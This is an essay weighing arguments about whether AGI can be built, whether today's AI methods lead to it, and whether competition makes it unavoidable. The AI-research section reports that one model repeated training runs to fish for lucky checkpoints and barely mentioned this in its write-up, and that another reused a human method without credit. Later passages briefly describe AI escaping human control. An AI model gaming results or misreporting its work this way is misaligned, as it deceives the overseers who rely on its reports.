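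This answer is correct, but it undermines the paper's conclusion about AGI, because engineers don't have to solve the general problem either. They also don't have to copy human behavior, since a system that matches people at every cognitive task would be an AGI even if it worked very differently. The paper treats "human-like" and "human-level" systems together, but its formal problem is only about human-like ones.

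Nearly every child starts without language and learns to behave like other people within about 20 years, from data far messier than Dr. Ingenia's. This has happened billions of times, so luck can't explain it. Luck is harder to rule out for evolution because of the observation selection effect, so the proof's defenders could still say that evolution was extraordinarily lucky.

Evolution has prepared children's brains for learning, but that doesn't exempt them from the theorem, which is supposed to cover every learning method, whatever it starts with. If the theorem applied to human behavior, and if the brain is a computer, as the paper grants, it would rule out children's learning too. So human behavior must be learnable in practice by a learner with the right starting point. The theorem doesn't tell us whether engineers can find one.

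Van Rooij and colleagues are more convincing about the word "inevitable". They argue that anyone who says a search is bound to succeed must show that a feasible procedure exists and that they have it. Guerzhoy agrees that nobody has proved AGI inevitable. Requiring this proof is fair for people who claim certainty but too strict for people who only think AGI is likely, since inventors often succeed without first proving that they will.

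## Whether improving today's AI systems leads to general intelligence

The current-methods claim is that improving today's kind of AI system is enough to reach AGI. If no theorem rules out learning a human-like mind from data, we have to judge this claim by what today's systems can do and how they are changing. They are improving very quickly. Many skeptics accept this but deny that it shows AGI is getting closer, because real progress on one thing doesn't always bring us closer to another.

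### Climbing trees to reach the Moon

In the 1960s, the logician Yehoshua Bar-Hillel complained of a "first-step fallacy" in AI, which is to treat an early success as the first step toward human-level intelligence without evidence that the later steps exist. Dreyfus (2007), in *Why Heideggerian AI Failed*, repeats his brother's joke that this is like claiming that the first monkey to climb a tree was "making progress towards flight to the moon".

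Dreyfus was writing about Cog, a humanoid robot planned by the roboticist Rodney Brooks and the philosopher Daniel Dennett. Brooks had already built robots that moved around much as insects do, by responding directly to their sensors. Cog was meant to speak, handle objects and protect itself, but the project achieved none of its goals and the robot ended up in a museum. Dennett said that the team had been making progress, but more slowly than it expected. Dreyfus objected that Dennett's claim assumes human intelligence is on a continuum with insect intelligence, so that any addition to an insect-like robot counts as progress toward a human-like one.

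Evolution followed a continuous path from simple nervous systems to human brains, but an engineer can't tell from the success of one small improvement whether it lies on such a path. The analogy of a monkey climbing a tree to reach the Moon is also less decisive than it seems, because some descendants of early tree-climbing primates did reach the Moon. They used a rocket rather than climbing higher, but hands that could grip a branch were useful for building it.

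Brooks later made a similar argument in *An Analogy For The State Of AI*. He compares early AI to balloons and gliders, and deep learning, the training of many-layered neural networks, to the engine that made powered flight possible. Brooks expects deep learning to change the world as much as airplanes did. But he compares reaching human-level intelligence to reaching the Moon, which no airplane can do, however much engineers improve it over the next 100 years. That would require someone to invent the equivalent of a rocket, which works on different principles.

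Brooks adds that nobody knows how hard the trip to general intelligence will be. If Earth were twice as wide and equally dense, its surface gravity would be twice as strong, and today's chemical rockets probably couldn't put people into orbit. Two hundred years ago, nobody could have shown whether such rockets would ever reach the Moon.

Brooks admits that he held the belief first and found the analogy afterward. The analogy explains his view well but gives little reason to share it, because it assumes that current methods can't reach human-level intelligence, just as airplanes can't reach the Moon. It is also hard to see how Brooks can be sure of this if nobody knows what human-level intelligence requires. One of his readers pointed out that there are many useful systems between today's AI and a human mind, whereas there is nothing useful between the Earth and the Moon. Building those systems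 might distract engineers from inventing a new approach, or it might supply parts of one.

The computer scientist Nicholas Carlini used to find this kind of argument convincing. In *My Thoughts on the Future of "AI"* (2025), he imagines people trying to reach the Moon with taller and taller towers, then hot-air balloons, and finally rockets. He now rejects the comparison because physics explains why towers and balloons can't reach the Moon, while no known law limits language models. Skeptics instead name particular things that language models supposedly can't do, as Carlini himself did in about 2021, when he thought that a system trained to predict the next word could never stay coherent for more than a few paragraphs.

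He asks skeptics to say in advance what would change their minds. He could think of only one barrier that might still hold, which was that language models can't create new knowledge. He found this claim hard to state precisely because most new ideas apply old ones to different problems.

Carlini wrote the essay a week before joining the AI company Anthropic, and he still expected something to stop language models from improving exponentially, though he had "no earthly idea" what. He also points out that progress can stop for non-technical reasons. NASA's share of the US federal budget grew about 40-fold in the seven years after 1958, and NASA put people on the Moon in 1969. By then its share was already falling, and after 1972 nobody went back for half a century, although someone extrapolating from the early 1960s would have expected a Moon base.

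### Copying a cell and designing one

Some skeptics compare AGI with synthetic life, meaning something like a bacterium designed from scratch. In 2010, the J. Craig Venter Institute made a living cell with a genome it assembled from manufactured DNA. In 2016 it removed much of that DNA, leaving the cell with the smallest genome of any organism that can reproduce by itself. But the researchers had copied the genes from nature, so we can learn little from these cells about whether anyone could design one from scratch.

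Language models may be misleading in the same way. They can write programs, but they learned how from programs and explanations that people had written. Their skill is therefore weak evidence that engineers know how to build a mind that could have invented programming.

The comparison also suggests why skeptics find it hard to say what is missing. Suppose a lab made droplets of fat that grew and divided. They would look more like life than earlier droplets did, but nobody could say whether they were 1 percent or 50 percent of the way to a living cell. A skeptic who predicted that the droplets would never digest sugar might be proved wrong a year later and still be right that a living cell was a long way off.

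A system that learned everything from people could still be an AGI, but it would have to match people at discovery. Researchers can test the synthetic-life comparison on this point. If language models mostly reproduce what people have already worked out, they should do badly on problems that nobody has solved.

### Is the ability to explain all or nothing?

The physicist David Deutsch gives a reason to think that some progress in AI brings us no closer to general intelligence. He argues that people differ from other animals because they can create new explanations, by guessing, criticizing the guess and trying again. In his view, a mind has this ability either fully or not at all, and a mind that has it can in principle explain anything that has an explanation.

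Critics have applied this view to language models. They accept that AI is superb at finding patterns when the rules are clear and a computer can reward correct answers. But where nobody can write down the rules, as in literature or a new science, they expect that people will have to make every leap to a new idea. If they are right, language models could improve at everything else without getting any closer to AGI. Some critics add that a true general intelligence needs desires of its own, which come from having to keep itself alive. But an AI system could match people at every cognitive task without having any desires.

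Even if Deutsch is right that the ability to explain is all or nothing, a gradual change could still produce it, just as steadily heated water starts to boil at a particular temperature. A language model might acquire the ability at some size or after some amount of training, without anyone inventing a new kind of system. Human brains are the only ones known to have the ability, so studying them can help us judge whether this is plausible.

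### The human brain as a large primate brain

The neuroscientist Suzana Herculano-Houzel and her colleagues tested whether human brains have a very different design from chimpanzee brains, as the large difference in abilities might suggest. They counted neurons by dissolving brain tissue and counting the cell nuclei. Humans have about 86 billion neurons, gorillas about 33 billion and chimpanzees 28 billion, according to *Genetic Mechanisms Underlying Cortical Evolution in Mammals*.

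Apart from its number of neurons, the human brain is surprisingly ordinary. *Brain scaling in mammalian evolution* reports that it has the mass expected of a primate brain with that many neurons, and that its cortex has the expected volume. The ratio of neurons in the cortex to neurons in the rest of the brain is also normal for a primate and isn't the highest. *The significance of the subplate for evolution and developmental plasticity* calls the human brain a "linearly scaled-up primate brain" and suggests that we may be cleverer simply because we have more neurons.

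Evolution may not have needed many genetic changes to enlarge the brain. *Intrinsic negative feedback as a limiting factor* attributes the growth mainly to changes in a few regulators, which let the brain keep growing at its fast fetal rate after birth. *A Connectomic Hypothesis for the Hominization of the Brain* (Changeux, Goulas and Hilgetag, 2020) proposes that size also explains much of what distinguishes human brain wiring. As a primate brain gets bigger, its connections become sparser and it divides into more specialized areas.

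If this is right, enlarging an existing design can produce abilities, such as algebra, that the smaller version lacks. That is encouraging for AI companies, which have made much of their progress by training larger networks on more data.

Biologists disagree about how much of the difference size explains. The total number of neurons can't fully explain it, because elephants have three times as many as we do. *The elephant brain in numbers* (Herculano-Houzel et al., 2014) reports 257 billion neurons in an African elephant's brain, but 251 billion of them were in the cerebellum, which helps to control movement. That leaves about 6 billion for everything else, while a human cortex alone has between 15 and 20 billion. These counts are compatible with the idea that the number of neurons in the cortex is what matters, but that would mean the location of neurons matters as well as their number.

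Researchers also dispute whether the prefrontal cortex, which people use for planning, grew disproportionately in human evolution. *Stereological estimation of total cell numbers* cites old measurements in which it makes up nearly 30 percent of the human neocortex and 17 percent of a chimpanzee's. *A Brain for Speech* calls the question contentious and interprets the recent evidence as showing that the prefrontal cortex grew together with other areas for complex thought.

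Human brains also differ from those of other primates in ways that neuron counts don't measure. *Unraveling mechanisms of human brain evolution* notes that even the brain areas people use for language exist in other primates, but describes many differences in cells and gene activity. Schmidt and Polleux (2022), in *Genetic Mechanisms Underlying the Evolution of Connectivity in the Human Cortex*, point to unusual electrical properties in human neurons and changes in how their connections develop. They conclude that the human brain is a large primate brain with its own circuit architecture.

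Both sides could be largely right, since a big increase in size and some small changes in wiring may each have been necessary. Either way, evolution enlarged a brain that was already a primate's. Tripling the number of neurons in a jellyfish would not have produced human intelligence. The human brain is therefore evidence that size can matter enormously once the design is right, but not that today's AI has the right design. The computation used to train leading language models triples about every eight months, and no single tripling has made as much difference as the step from apes to humans.

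Steven Byrnes, who expects engineers to write AGI's learning algorithm themselves, is pessimistic about language models. He infers from the human brain that there is a fairly simple method of general learning which nobody has discovered and which language models lack. In *Foom & Doom 1*, he describes the cortex as more or less one learning algorithm, repeated across about 100 million similar units. People invented farming, science and rockets with the same brain design. He expects that a computer with one gaming graphics card could train an AGI that used the undiscovered method.

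Byrnes therefore accepts that AGI is reachable but rejects the claim that current methods will lead to it. He predicts, for example, that language models will never write a business plan, found a company and grow it to a billion dollars a year in revenue without human help. According to The Decoder, a growing number of AI researchers also consider language models a dead end and want new designs. But Byrnes explicitly doesn't argue for his prediction in that essay, and the existence of a better method wouldn't show that the current one must fail.

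### Problems that nobody had solved

AI's progress in mathematics since 2025 is very hard to reconcile with some of these doubts. FrontierMath is a collection of difficult problems that Epoch AI uses to test AI systems. In July 2025, the best system solved about 5 percent of its hardest tier. In September 2026, GPT-6 Astra scored 97.6 percent on a revised version. These scores alone don't refute the idea that AI only reproduces what people know, since people wrote the problems and knew the answers.

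The Riemann hypothesis is a better test because nobody knew how to prove it. Bernhard Riemann proposed it in 1859. If it is true, the prime numbers are spread out regularly enough that the standard estimate of how many there are below a large number x is off by not much more than √x, or about a million when x is a trillion.

On November 20, 2026, Levent Alpöge of Anthropic announced that he and the company's AI model Claude had proved the Riemann hypothesis. MoveTheNeedle.news' *AI-assisted proof of the Riemann hypothesis passes independent checks* (2026) reports that Alpöge guided the search from a simpler setting to one where two ideas might work together, and that he credits Claude with a crucial suggestion late in the argument. The proof is about 17 million lines of code in Lean, a language that lets a computer check every step. Two organizations that develop Lean and its mathematical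 library endorsed the proof the next day.

A language model has therefore helped to create important new knowledge, which Carlini thought such models might remain unable to do. The comparison with synthetic life also fits this case poorly, since Claude couldn't have copied a proof that didn't exist. Alpöge chose the direction, though, so the AI didn't do the research alone.

Someone who agrees with Deutsch could reply that a proof is not necessarily an explanation. Romero (2026), in *AI Just Cracked the Hardest Problem in Mathematics. It Will Change Everything*, reports that Alpöge tried to produce a version people could read, but it ran to more than 250,000 pages and he called it an "unreadable travesty of slop". We now know that the Riemann hypothesis is true, but we don't know why in any useful sense. Mathematics also has the clear rules and checkable answers that critics said would suit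 AI.

This reply works less well for a proof that came a month earlier. AI had proved the quasi-Riemann hypothesis, a weaker statement on which the error grows no faster than xᵃ for some fixed number a below 1. According to Quanta Magazine's *AI Proved the Quasi-Riemann Hypothesis. What Happens Now?* (2026), human experts unpacked that proof, and one mathematician called the implications "staggering". If experts could find understandable ideas in the proof, AI had produced something close to an explanation. Defenders of the all-or-nothing view could still say that mathematics is a special case, but that is hard to square with Deutsch's own version, in which a mind that can explain one thing is supposed to be able to explain the rest.

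### Whether AI can invent better AI

Inventing a new kind of AI differs from proving a theorem because nobody knows in advance what a correct answer looks like. The ability to invent new kinds of AI matters most if today's methods turn out not to be enough.

OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) measures how well the company's AI agents, which carry out long tasks by themselves, do its research. In October 2026, they completed an estimated 46 percent of the tasks that would take a person two to four hours, up from 23 percent in March. *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* (Udinmwen, 2026) reports that they succeeded at 79 percent of the tasks that involved monitoring training runs but failed at 75 percent of those that involved complex code for running finished models. Both kinds of work are part of a researcher's job, but they don't require original ideas about how to build AI.

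In *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?*, Owen and Bye (2026) tested originality more directly. They chose a training method recently published by human researchers, in which a model teaches itself from its previous mistakes. They then asked two AI models that had never seen the paper to invent their own method that worked as well. Each model got 3,000 hours of computing on specialized chips and no internet access.

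Neither model came close to matching the human method. GPT-5.6 Sol achieved 35 percent of that method's improvement on a generous assessment, but only 15 percent after Owen and Bye accounted for how much its method slowed training, and it seems to have copied earlier methods. Claude Fable 5's method was practically useless. Both models repeated nearly identical training runs until one scored better by chance. Fable 5 wrote that its repeats were "purely to fish for better checkpoints", meaning saved versions of the trained model that happened to do well, but its final write-up barely mentioned the repeats.

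Newer models did better, but the paper was probably in their training data. They still didn't match its results, which suggests that they have trouble both coming up with ideas and carrying them out. GPT-6 Astra got the best score by partly rebuilding the human method, without crediting the source.

This is good evidence that AI can't yet replace AI researchers. It is weaker evidence that AI can't invent anything, because Owen and Bye selected a human method that had worked. Most ideas researchers try don't work, and a typical human team with the same budget might also have failed to match this method. A fairer comparison would give the same task to people who hadn't seen the paper.

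*Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* came to a similar conclusion with a different test. Its researchers gave agents the central questions of two unpublished papers, along with six days and thousands of dollars of computing, and asked the papers' human authors to grade the results. The agents did all the engineering without help but made no substantial progress on the questions. In one run of an earlier test, *ResearchGym* (2026), an agent beat the published solution from a paper that a leading machine-learning conference had highlighted, but agents did this too rarely to be reliable.

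AI also seems to be poor at learning from long experience. Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026) describes an experiment in which models repeatedly played a complicated board game called Earthborne Rangers. As of July 2026, they had shown little sign of improving with practice. Even box jellyfish learn from bumping into things, though they learn only how far away an obstacle is. This weakness alone would keep AI models from being AGI if it persisted.

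Results on ordinary office work are in between. *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) graded AI on jobs that Epoch's staff do regularly, such as graphic design and planning research projects, by the standards they apply to people. The best models scored 65 percent on average. In February, a colleague had tested AI on a smaller set of his own tasks, and it failed all of them. Hong and colleagues warn that benchmarks can exaggerate practical ability because they favor tasks that are easy to grade and because developers sometimes train models specifically to do well on them.

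### AI that speeds up its own development

AI can speed up the invention of new methods without inventing them alone. In November 2026, METR, an organization that tests AI systems, published an investigation of how much AI was speeding up research at Anthropic. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) summarizes the findings. Anthropic's models had been improving about twice as fast since October 2025 as in the year and a half before, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times as fast. AI's contribution to the research probably accounted for most of the acceleration. METR saw no bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration.

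Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, calculates that a naive extrapolation implies superintelligence within a year if the acceleration compounds. That estimate could be too early, even though her forecast from biological comparisons was too late, because research may get harder as researchers use up the easier ideas.

A skeptic can also object that the speedup METR estimates may not be progress toward AGI. The estimate relies on an index that combines scores from many benchmarks. If those benchmarks leave out something essential, such as learning on the job, the index could rise twice as fast without AGI getting any closer. Better tests would help, but Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) find in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that the abilities relevant to AI research are also getting harder to measure.

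### The skeptics' case in November 2026

In *Good News and Bad News About AGI and Climate Change*, Hattiangadi, Dubhashi and colleagues (2026) call the expectation that companies will soon achieve AGI "baseless". They are replying to a paper by Alan Chan, Geoffrey Hinton, Yoshua Bengio and others, who predict that AI research will be fully automated by 2028 and superhuman AI will follow quickly. Hattiangadi and colleagues argue that nobody has a precise plan for building AGI. Progress could stall for lack of better hardware, data or designs, or because it requires a breakthrough in cognitive science that nobody has made.

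They are right that there is no precise plan, and the results from 2025 and 2026 do not provide one. They may also be right about bottlenecks. METR did not find any at Anthropic, but that is only weak evidence against that view, because a bottleneck can stay hidden until progress elsewhere exposes it.

Their weakest claim is that there is "no evidence" that AI systems are even remotely likely to work out how to build AGI on their own. The tests by Owen and Bye support them on what AI could do alone in 2026. But there is some evidence, though it isn't conclusive. The rate at which OpenAI's agents complete research tasks doubled in seven months, and METR published its findings about Anthropic the day after the article appeared.

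Hattiangadi and colleagues also ask why machines should be able to build something more intelligent than people if people don't know how to. Mathematicians didn't know how to prove the Riemann hypothesis either, but a machine helped prove it. Evolution is a simpler counterexample, since it produced human intelligence without any knowledge.

Their clearest mistake is to infer a probability. They reasonably call the claim that AGI is imminent "highly uncertain", but then conclude that any rational estimate of the danger from it must be "vanishingly slim". Not knowing how to build AGI is a reason to avoid confident predictions in either direction. In 1960, nobody had a complete plan for landing on the Moon, but anyone who put the chance of a landing within the decade at almost zero would have been badly wrong.

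The comparisons with towers, airplanes and monkeys leave out the possibility that an AI system, unlike an airplane, might help to invent its own replacement. Byrnes considers this unlikely. He expects language models to be about as useful as search engines to the people who discover the missing method. But his example of an insight that might stay hidden for a long time despite a large reward was the proof of the Riemann hypothesis, and a language model has since contributed a crucial idea to a proof of it. If language models do the same for AI, improving them could still be the fastest way to reach AGI, even if Byrnes is right that they will never become AGI themselves.

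## Whether competition makes AGI unavoidable or people can decline to build it

Even if research can produce AGI, people might decide not to build it, but according to the unavoidability claim, they have no such choice. The English novelist Samuel Butler worried about this in 1863, four years after Darwin published *On the Origin of Species*. In a newspaper article that Boudry and Friederich quote in *The Selfish Machine?*, Butler predicted a time when "the machines will hold the real supremacy over the world and its inhabitants". He urged people to destroy every machine immediately, and added that if they couldn't, they had already become the machines' servants.

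Boudry and Friederich note that many early predictions of this kind assumed that evolution drives life toward greater perfection, with machines as the next stage. Natural selection has no such aim, so people who think AGI is unavoidable need another driver of technological progress, and most of them choose competition.

### Inventions that several people made at once

Technological determinism is the view that human choices barely alter the course of technology. Barnett, Besiroglu and Erdil (2025) defend a strong version of it in *The future of AI is already written*. They argue that humanity will develop "roughly the same technologies, in roughly the same order" whatever people choose. They compare civilization to a stream running into a valley, which people can delay with barriers but can't stop. They founded Mechanize, a company that aims to automate the whole economy, and they predict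 that AI will inevitably replace human workers in virtually every job. This prediction goes a little beyond AGI because it includes physical work.

Their first argument is that inventions tend to appear soon after they become possible, often from several people working independently. In 1886, Charles Martin Hall in the United States and Paul Héroult in France separately discovered the process that smelters still use to make aluminum. Frank Whittle in Britain and Hans von Ohain in Germany both ran jet engines in the spring of 1937. On February 14, 1876, lawyers for Alexander Graham Bell and Elisha Gray filed papers for nearly identical telephones. The sociologist Robert K. Merton concluded that independent multiple discoveries are the normal pattern in science, and that discoveries made by only one person are the ones that need special explanation.

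Kevin Kelly rejects the idea of an evolutionary ladder, but in his 2010 book *What Technology Wants* he compares repeated invention with convergent evolution. Barnett and colleagues make the same comparison, using the camera-like eyes that vertebrates and octopuses evolved separately. Kelly's determinism is milder than theirs because he thinks the general form of an invention is inevitable but its details depend on people. In his view, the telephone was bound to appear, but the iPhone was not.

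These examples show that one inventor's refusal rarely matters. If Bell had given up, Gray would have produced a telephone. But nobody was trying to stop the telephone, so its history doesn't show whether people could have stopped it by acting together. Merton's pattern is also biased in much the same way as our evidence about the evolution of intelligence, because historians can count inventions made by one person or by several, but not those that nobody made.

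The leading AI companies adopt similar methods at about the same time because, according to *On Inevitability*, the same small group of researchers keeps moving between them. This is a simpler explanation than another case of simultaneous invention like that of Hall and Héroult, who had no such connection.

Barnett and colleagues have better evidence in civilizations that really were isolated. When Cortés reached Mexico in 1519, the Aztecs and the Spanish had been separate for more than 10,000 years, yet both had irrigation, street grids, currency, tax officials and professional armies. But the similarities have limits. People in ancient Mexico put wheels on small clay figures but never used them for transport. Chinese printers had movable type about 400 years before Gutenberg, and it changed China far less than it changed Europe.

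A determinist could answer, probably correctly, that local conditions explain both cases, since Mexico had no draft animals and Chinese has thousands of characters. But if a society's use of a technology depends on its circumstances, those circumstances include its laws.

### Whether competition favors whoever builds

The second argument for AGI being unavoidable is that anyone who declines to build it will lose to someone who doesn't. Hendrycks (2023) puts this in Darwinian terms in *Natural Selection Favors AIs over Humans*. He expects companies and countries to hand over more and more decisions to AI as it gets cheaper and better, and says those that resist "will simply be outcompeted". He is mainly concerned with what AI systems will be like, and fears that selection will make them selfish, but his reasoning could apply equally to the people who build them.

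He relies on three conditions for natural selection that the biologist Richard Lewontin formulated:

- Variation: individuals differ.
- Retention: later versions resemble earlier ones.
- Differential fitness: some variants spread faster than others.

None of these conditions requires genes, so AI companies can meet them. Some companies are more cautious than others, each keeps many of its policies from year to year, and companies with better models attract more money and customers.

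Boudry and Friederich accept that AI development can meet Lewontin's conditions but argue that the conditions are little help in predicting where selection will lead. Dog breeding also meets them, since dogs vary, puppies resemble their parents, and some dogs have more puppies than others. Yet many breeds became gentle and obedient because breeders decided which dogs would reproduce. Breeders who want fighting dogs can produce them the same way.

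Boudry and Friederich therefore treat selection as Darwinian to varying degrees, using a framework from Peter Godfrey-Smith. In the most Darwinian cases, traits pass from parents to offspring, change comes in small steps, and nobody with foresight chooses the winners. AI development differs on all three counts. Companies copy each other's ideas, engineers sometimes redesign a system from scratch, and people decide which systems to release. Boudry and Friederich compare today's AI to a domesticated animal. They agree with Hendrycks that AI would be very dangerous if it "went feral", meaning that it copied itself without human control and competed for resources.

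Competition can also reward caution. Airlines compete partly on safety, because passengers avoid airlines they think are unsafe. Security failures before the 1988 Lockerbie bombing contributed to Pan Am's bankruptcy. Nuclear power also became safer over the decades, although critics had predicted that competing companies would cut corners.

These industries show that customers and regulators can change what competition rewards, but nobody gave up airplanes, so the examples don't show that customers and regulators can make competitors abandon a product. Most customers currently want more capable AI. Boudry and Friederich also concede that AI may be harder to regulate than a reactor, because a reactor can fail in only a few well-understood ways, while a general AI could cause harm in many ways that nobody has listed.

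The selection argument has a more basic gap, which is that selection can favor builders over non-builders only if there are some builders. If every company has to stop, none loses customers to a rival that carried on. Hendrycks himself says that unprecedented coordination could thwart natural selection. A government can impose such coordination on companies within its borders, but no authority can impose it on governments. The argument that AGI is unavoidable is therefore strongest for rival countries.

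### A race between two countries

Abraham, Kavner and Moon (2025), in *A Prisoner's Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence*, a report for RAND, analyze this rivalry with a simple game. Two countries decide at the same time whether to develop AGI carefully or to rush. The game has four quantities:

- A is the value of getting AGI first.
- B is the smaller value of getting it second.
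- x is the chance that a careful country still wins against one that rushes. It is less than one half.
- c is the cost to both countries if either of them rushes, for example because someone loses control of the AI.

If both countries make the same choice, each has an even chance of coming first. Rushing improves a country's chance by 0.5 − x, and coming first instead of second is worth A − B. The advantage from rushing is therefore

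g = (0.5 − x)(A − B).

Suppose, with invented numbers, that A is 10, B is 2 and x is 0.25. Then g is 0.25 × 8 = 2. The first country's payoffs depend on how dangerous rushing is:

| First country | Second country | Payoff to the first if c = 1 | Payoff to the first if c = 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Careful | Careful | 6 | 6 |
| Rushes | Careful | 7 | 5 |
| Careful | Rushes | 3 | 1 |
| Rushes | Rushes | 5 | 3 |

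When c is 1, the first country does better by rushing, whatever the second does. It gets 7 instead of 6 if the second is careful, and 5 instead of 3 if the second rushes. The same is true for the second country, so both rush and get 5, although each would have got 6 if both had been careful. This is a prisoner's dilemma, and it arises whenever g is greater than c.

When c is 3, a country no longer does better by rushing if its rival is careful, because it gets 5 instead of 6. It still does better by rushing if its rival rushes, because it gets 3 instead of 1. Game theorists call this a coordination game. Both countries can be careful without either wanting to change, or both can rush because each expects the other to.

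How much suspicion can a careful country tolerate? Let q be the probability it gives to the rival rushing. By being careful, it gives up the advantage g, and it avoids the cost c only if the rival is careful too. So it should be careful if

(1 − q) × c > g.

If c is 3 and g is 2, caution is the better choice only when q is below one third. If c were 10 and g were still 2, caution would be better whenever q was below 80 percent. Verification helps by lowering q. With g at 2, inspections that cut q from 50 to 10 percent would make caution worthwhile at any c above 2.2, rather than only above 4.

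A belief in danger helps by raising c, but both countries have to hold it. If the second country thinks c is only 1, it will rush, and the first country has nothing to gain from caution. Abraham and colleagues conclude that countries need a common assessment of the danger and a way to check on each other. Countries could also make coming second less disastrous. If the winner promised to share the benefits, so that B rose from 2 to 6, g would fall to 1 and a smaller danger would justify caution.

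#### Whether to build at all

We can't use the RAND game to determine whether AGI is unavoidable, because the game assumes that one of the two countries will build it. In a modified version without this assumption, each country can either build AGI or refrain, and the payoff is zero if both refrain. A country that builds alone gains g and its rival loses g. If both build, their advantages cancel out. If either builds, both also lose c.

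A country that expects its rival to refrain gets zero by refraining and g − c by building. If it expects its rival to build, refraining leaves it g worse off than building. As before, refraining is better if (1 − q) × c is greater than g. Two self-interested rivals could therefore decline to build AGI indefinitely if both thought it dangerous enough and trusted each other enough. This version leaves out benefits that AGI might bring to both countries, such as new medicines. Including them would make refraining less attractive.

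If a country is certain that its rival will build AGI regardless, q is 1 and the left side of the rule is zero, so building is the better choice no matter how dangerous AGI is. Believing that AGI is unavoidable can therefore help bring it about.

#### Detecting a cheat in time

Countries don't make this decision only once. Abraham and colleagues also consider a game with many rounds, in each of which AGI may or may not arrive. Both countries agree to be careful, and if either rushes, the other rushes from then on. Ignoring whatever the countries earn along the way, their formula implies that the agreement holds if

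c > r × g,

where r is the chance that AGI arrives before the other country responds. In the example with c at 1 and g at 2, a single round gave a prisoner's dilemma. Over many rounds, the agreement holds if r is below 50 percent, because a cheat would probably not win before its rival started rushing too.

The speed of AI research therefore matters. If AGI is decades away, inspectors have plenty of time to notice cheating. If AI is rapidly accelerating its own development, a secret project might succeed within months, and r could be high. Countries would find it easier to agree not to build AGI while it is still far off, but fewer people take the danger seriously then.

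The model also assumes that two countries rushing is no more dangerous than one, so a country whose rival is already rushing may as well rush too. If a second rushing country instead added a further cost of 3, then in the example with c at 3, a country facing a rushing rival would get 0 by rushing and 1 by being careful. Caution would then be better whatever the rival did. Abraham and colleagues acknowledge that a change like this could alter the outcome, and nobody knows which assumption is closer to the truth.

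### Controlling the chips

Rivals can verify an agreement only if AGI projects are hard to hide. *On Inevitability* argues that they are, because advancing the most capable AI costs hundreds of billions of dollars and only two companies, both in the same city, are at the front. Borretti thinks it would have been much easier to call the spread of nuclear weapons inevitable, since even North Korea built them. That count of companies leaves out Google, but governments could watch even ten.

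The physicist Anthony Aguirre makes a similar case in Chapter 8 of his essay *Keep the Future Human* (2025). He points out that the only known way to make powerful general AI requires enormous computations, so "there is a sense in which *not* doing them is easy." Software crosses borders at no cost, but advanced chips, which he compares to enriched uranium, are scarce and extremely difficult to manufacture.

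Chips are easier to regulate than uranium in one way, because manufacturers can build controls into them. Many phones already run only approved operating systems. Aguirre proposes AI chips that would report their location, connect only to approved chips, and stop working after a licensed amount of computation. A regulator could then stop a project by withholding the next license.

He doesn't think companies will stop by themselves, or that one country could solve the problem alone, since developers could move elsewhere. Governments would have to restrain companies and then make agreements with each other.

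This plan becomes less effective as AI needs less hardware. If algorithms keep getting about three times as efficient every year, a training run that takes a huge data center today will need about 240 times less computation in five years, and a fixed limit will no longer cover it. Controlling data centers also won't be enough if someone finds the method Steven Byrnes expects, which could train an AGI on a single graphics card.

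A proposal by Scher, Abecassis and colleagues at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute takes this into account by calling for limits on dangerous AI research as well as on the size of training runs. A coalition led by the United States and China would impose these limits to halt progress toward superintelligence until it can proceed safely. Research is much harder to police than a data center, because a few people with an idea can do it. Hardware controls could therefore delay AGI considerably, but governments would have to keep tightening them to prevent it permanently.

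### Two technologies that people held back

People have slowed or abandoned many technologies that looked valuable. Katja Grace, who studies forecasts about AI, lists examples in the 2022 essay *Let's think about slowing down AI*, including nuclear power, human cloning, genetically modified food and geoengineering. Barnett and colleagues discuss the first two and think neither precedent will help people stop AI.

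Like AGI, nuclear power needs a few large, expensive facilities that inspectors can easily find, has great economic value, and is feared by many people. Regulation and public opposition nearly ended new reactor construction in the United States. *On Inevitability* takes this as evidence that modern societies will give up large benefits to avoid a risk, and argues that they could do the same with AI.

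Barnett and colleagues reply that nuclear power was easy to give up because coal, gas and dams also produce electricity. AGI would have no such substitute. It also has to be built only once, which matters at least as much. Its opponents therefore need everyone to refrain, whereas opponents of nuclear power can count every canceled reactor as a success. More than 400 reactors still operate, and China is building more of them than any other country, so Borretti's description of nuclear power as "effectively illegal everywhere" is overstated.

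Human cloning is closer to AGI in this respect. Scientists announced the birth of Dolly, the first mammal cloned from an adult cell, in 1997, and researchers in China cloned monkeys about 20 years later. Yet nobody has credibly reported the birth of a cloned human. A cloning project would need only a small laboratory, so it would be much easier to hide than a data center full of AI chips. People all over the world can evidently refrain from something even without strict verification.

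They had little reason to clone people, however. Cloning is medically risky, repugnant to many, and of no obvious use to a company or an army. Barnett and colleagues accept that human cloning appears to be a genuine counterexample to their view, but argue that it would take decades or centuries to give anyone a competitive advantage. AGI could give its owner an advantage almost immediately.

They suggest nuclear weapons as the fairest test, because nothing else can replace them, and many countries built them despite efforts to limit their spread. But that record is mixed too. President Kennedy warned in 1963 that 15 to 25 countries might have nuclear weapons by the 1970s, but only nine have them today, and Sweden and Switzerland abandoned their programs. Governments slowed the spread partly by controlling enriched uranium, which supports Aguirre's comparison with chips. However, opponents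 of AGI need to stop it from being built at all, and governments did not prevent the first nuclear bomb.

Barnett and colleagues' other examples are about technologies that already existed. Britain made it illegal to export industrial machinery in the early 19th century, but smugglers took the designs abroad. In the 1990s, the United States tried to restrict strong encryption, and the software spread over the internet anyway. A finished AGI might spread like encryption software, since anyone who stole the files could copy them. This is a good reason to doubt that people could contain AGI after someone had built it, but it is weaker evidence about whether they could stop anyone from building it.

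None of these technologies had all three of AGI's important features: it might be extremely valuable, it might be extremely dangerous, and it currently depends on scarce equipment. Barnett and colleagues are probably right that people seldom give up a technology with quick and overwhelming advantages. But someone who expects AGI to escape human control doesn't think its owner would get those advantages, which is why Borretti expects China to cooperate once its leaders understand the danger. Whether people can refrain from building AGI depends partly on whether they think it would benefit the builder.

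### Whether calling AGI inevitable helps to make it so

Technical experts disagree about this as much as anyone else. Fisher and Severini (2025) offer an explanation in *Making AI Inevitable*, which examines the debate over whether AGI will transform society. They found that people's positions depend less on facts about AI than on philosophical views about the history and future of technology. The two sides disagree about whether intelligence can exist outside living things, how far ahead anyone can sensibly predict, and what long-term course technology takes.

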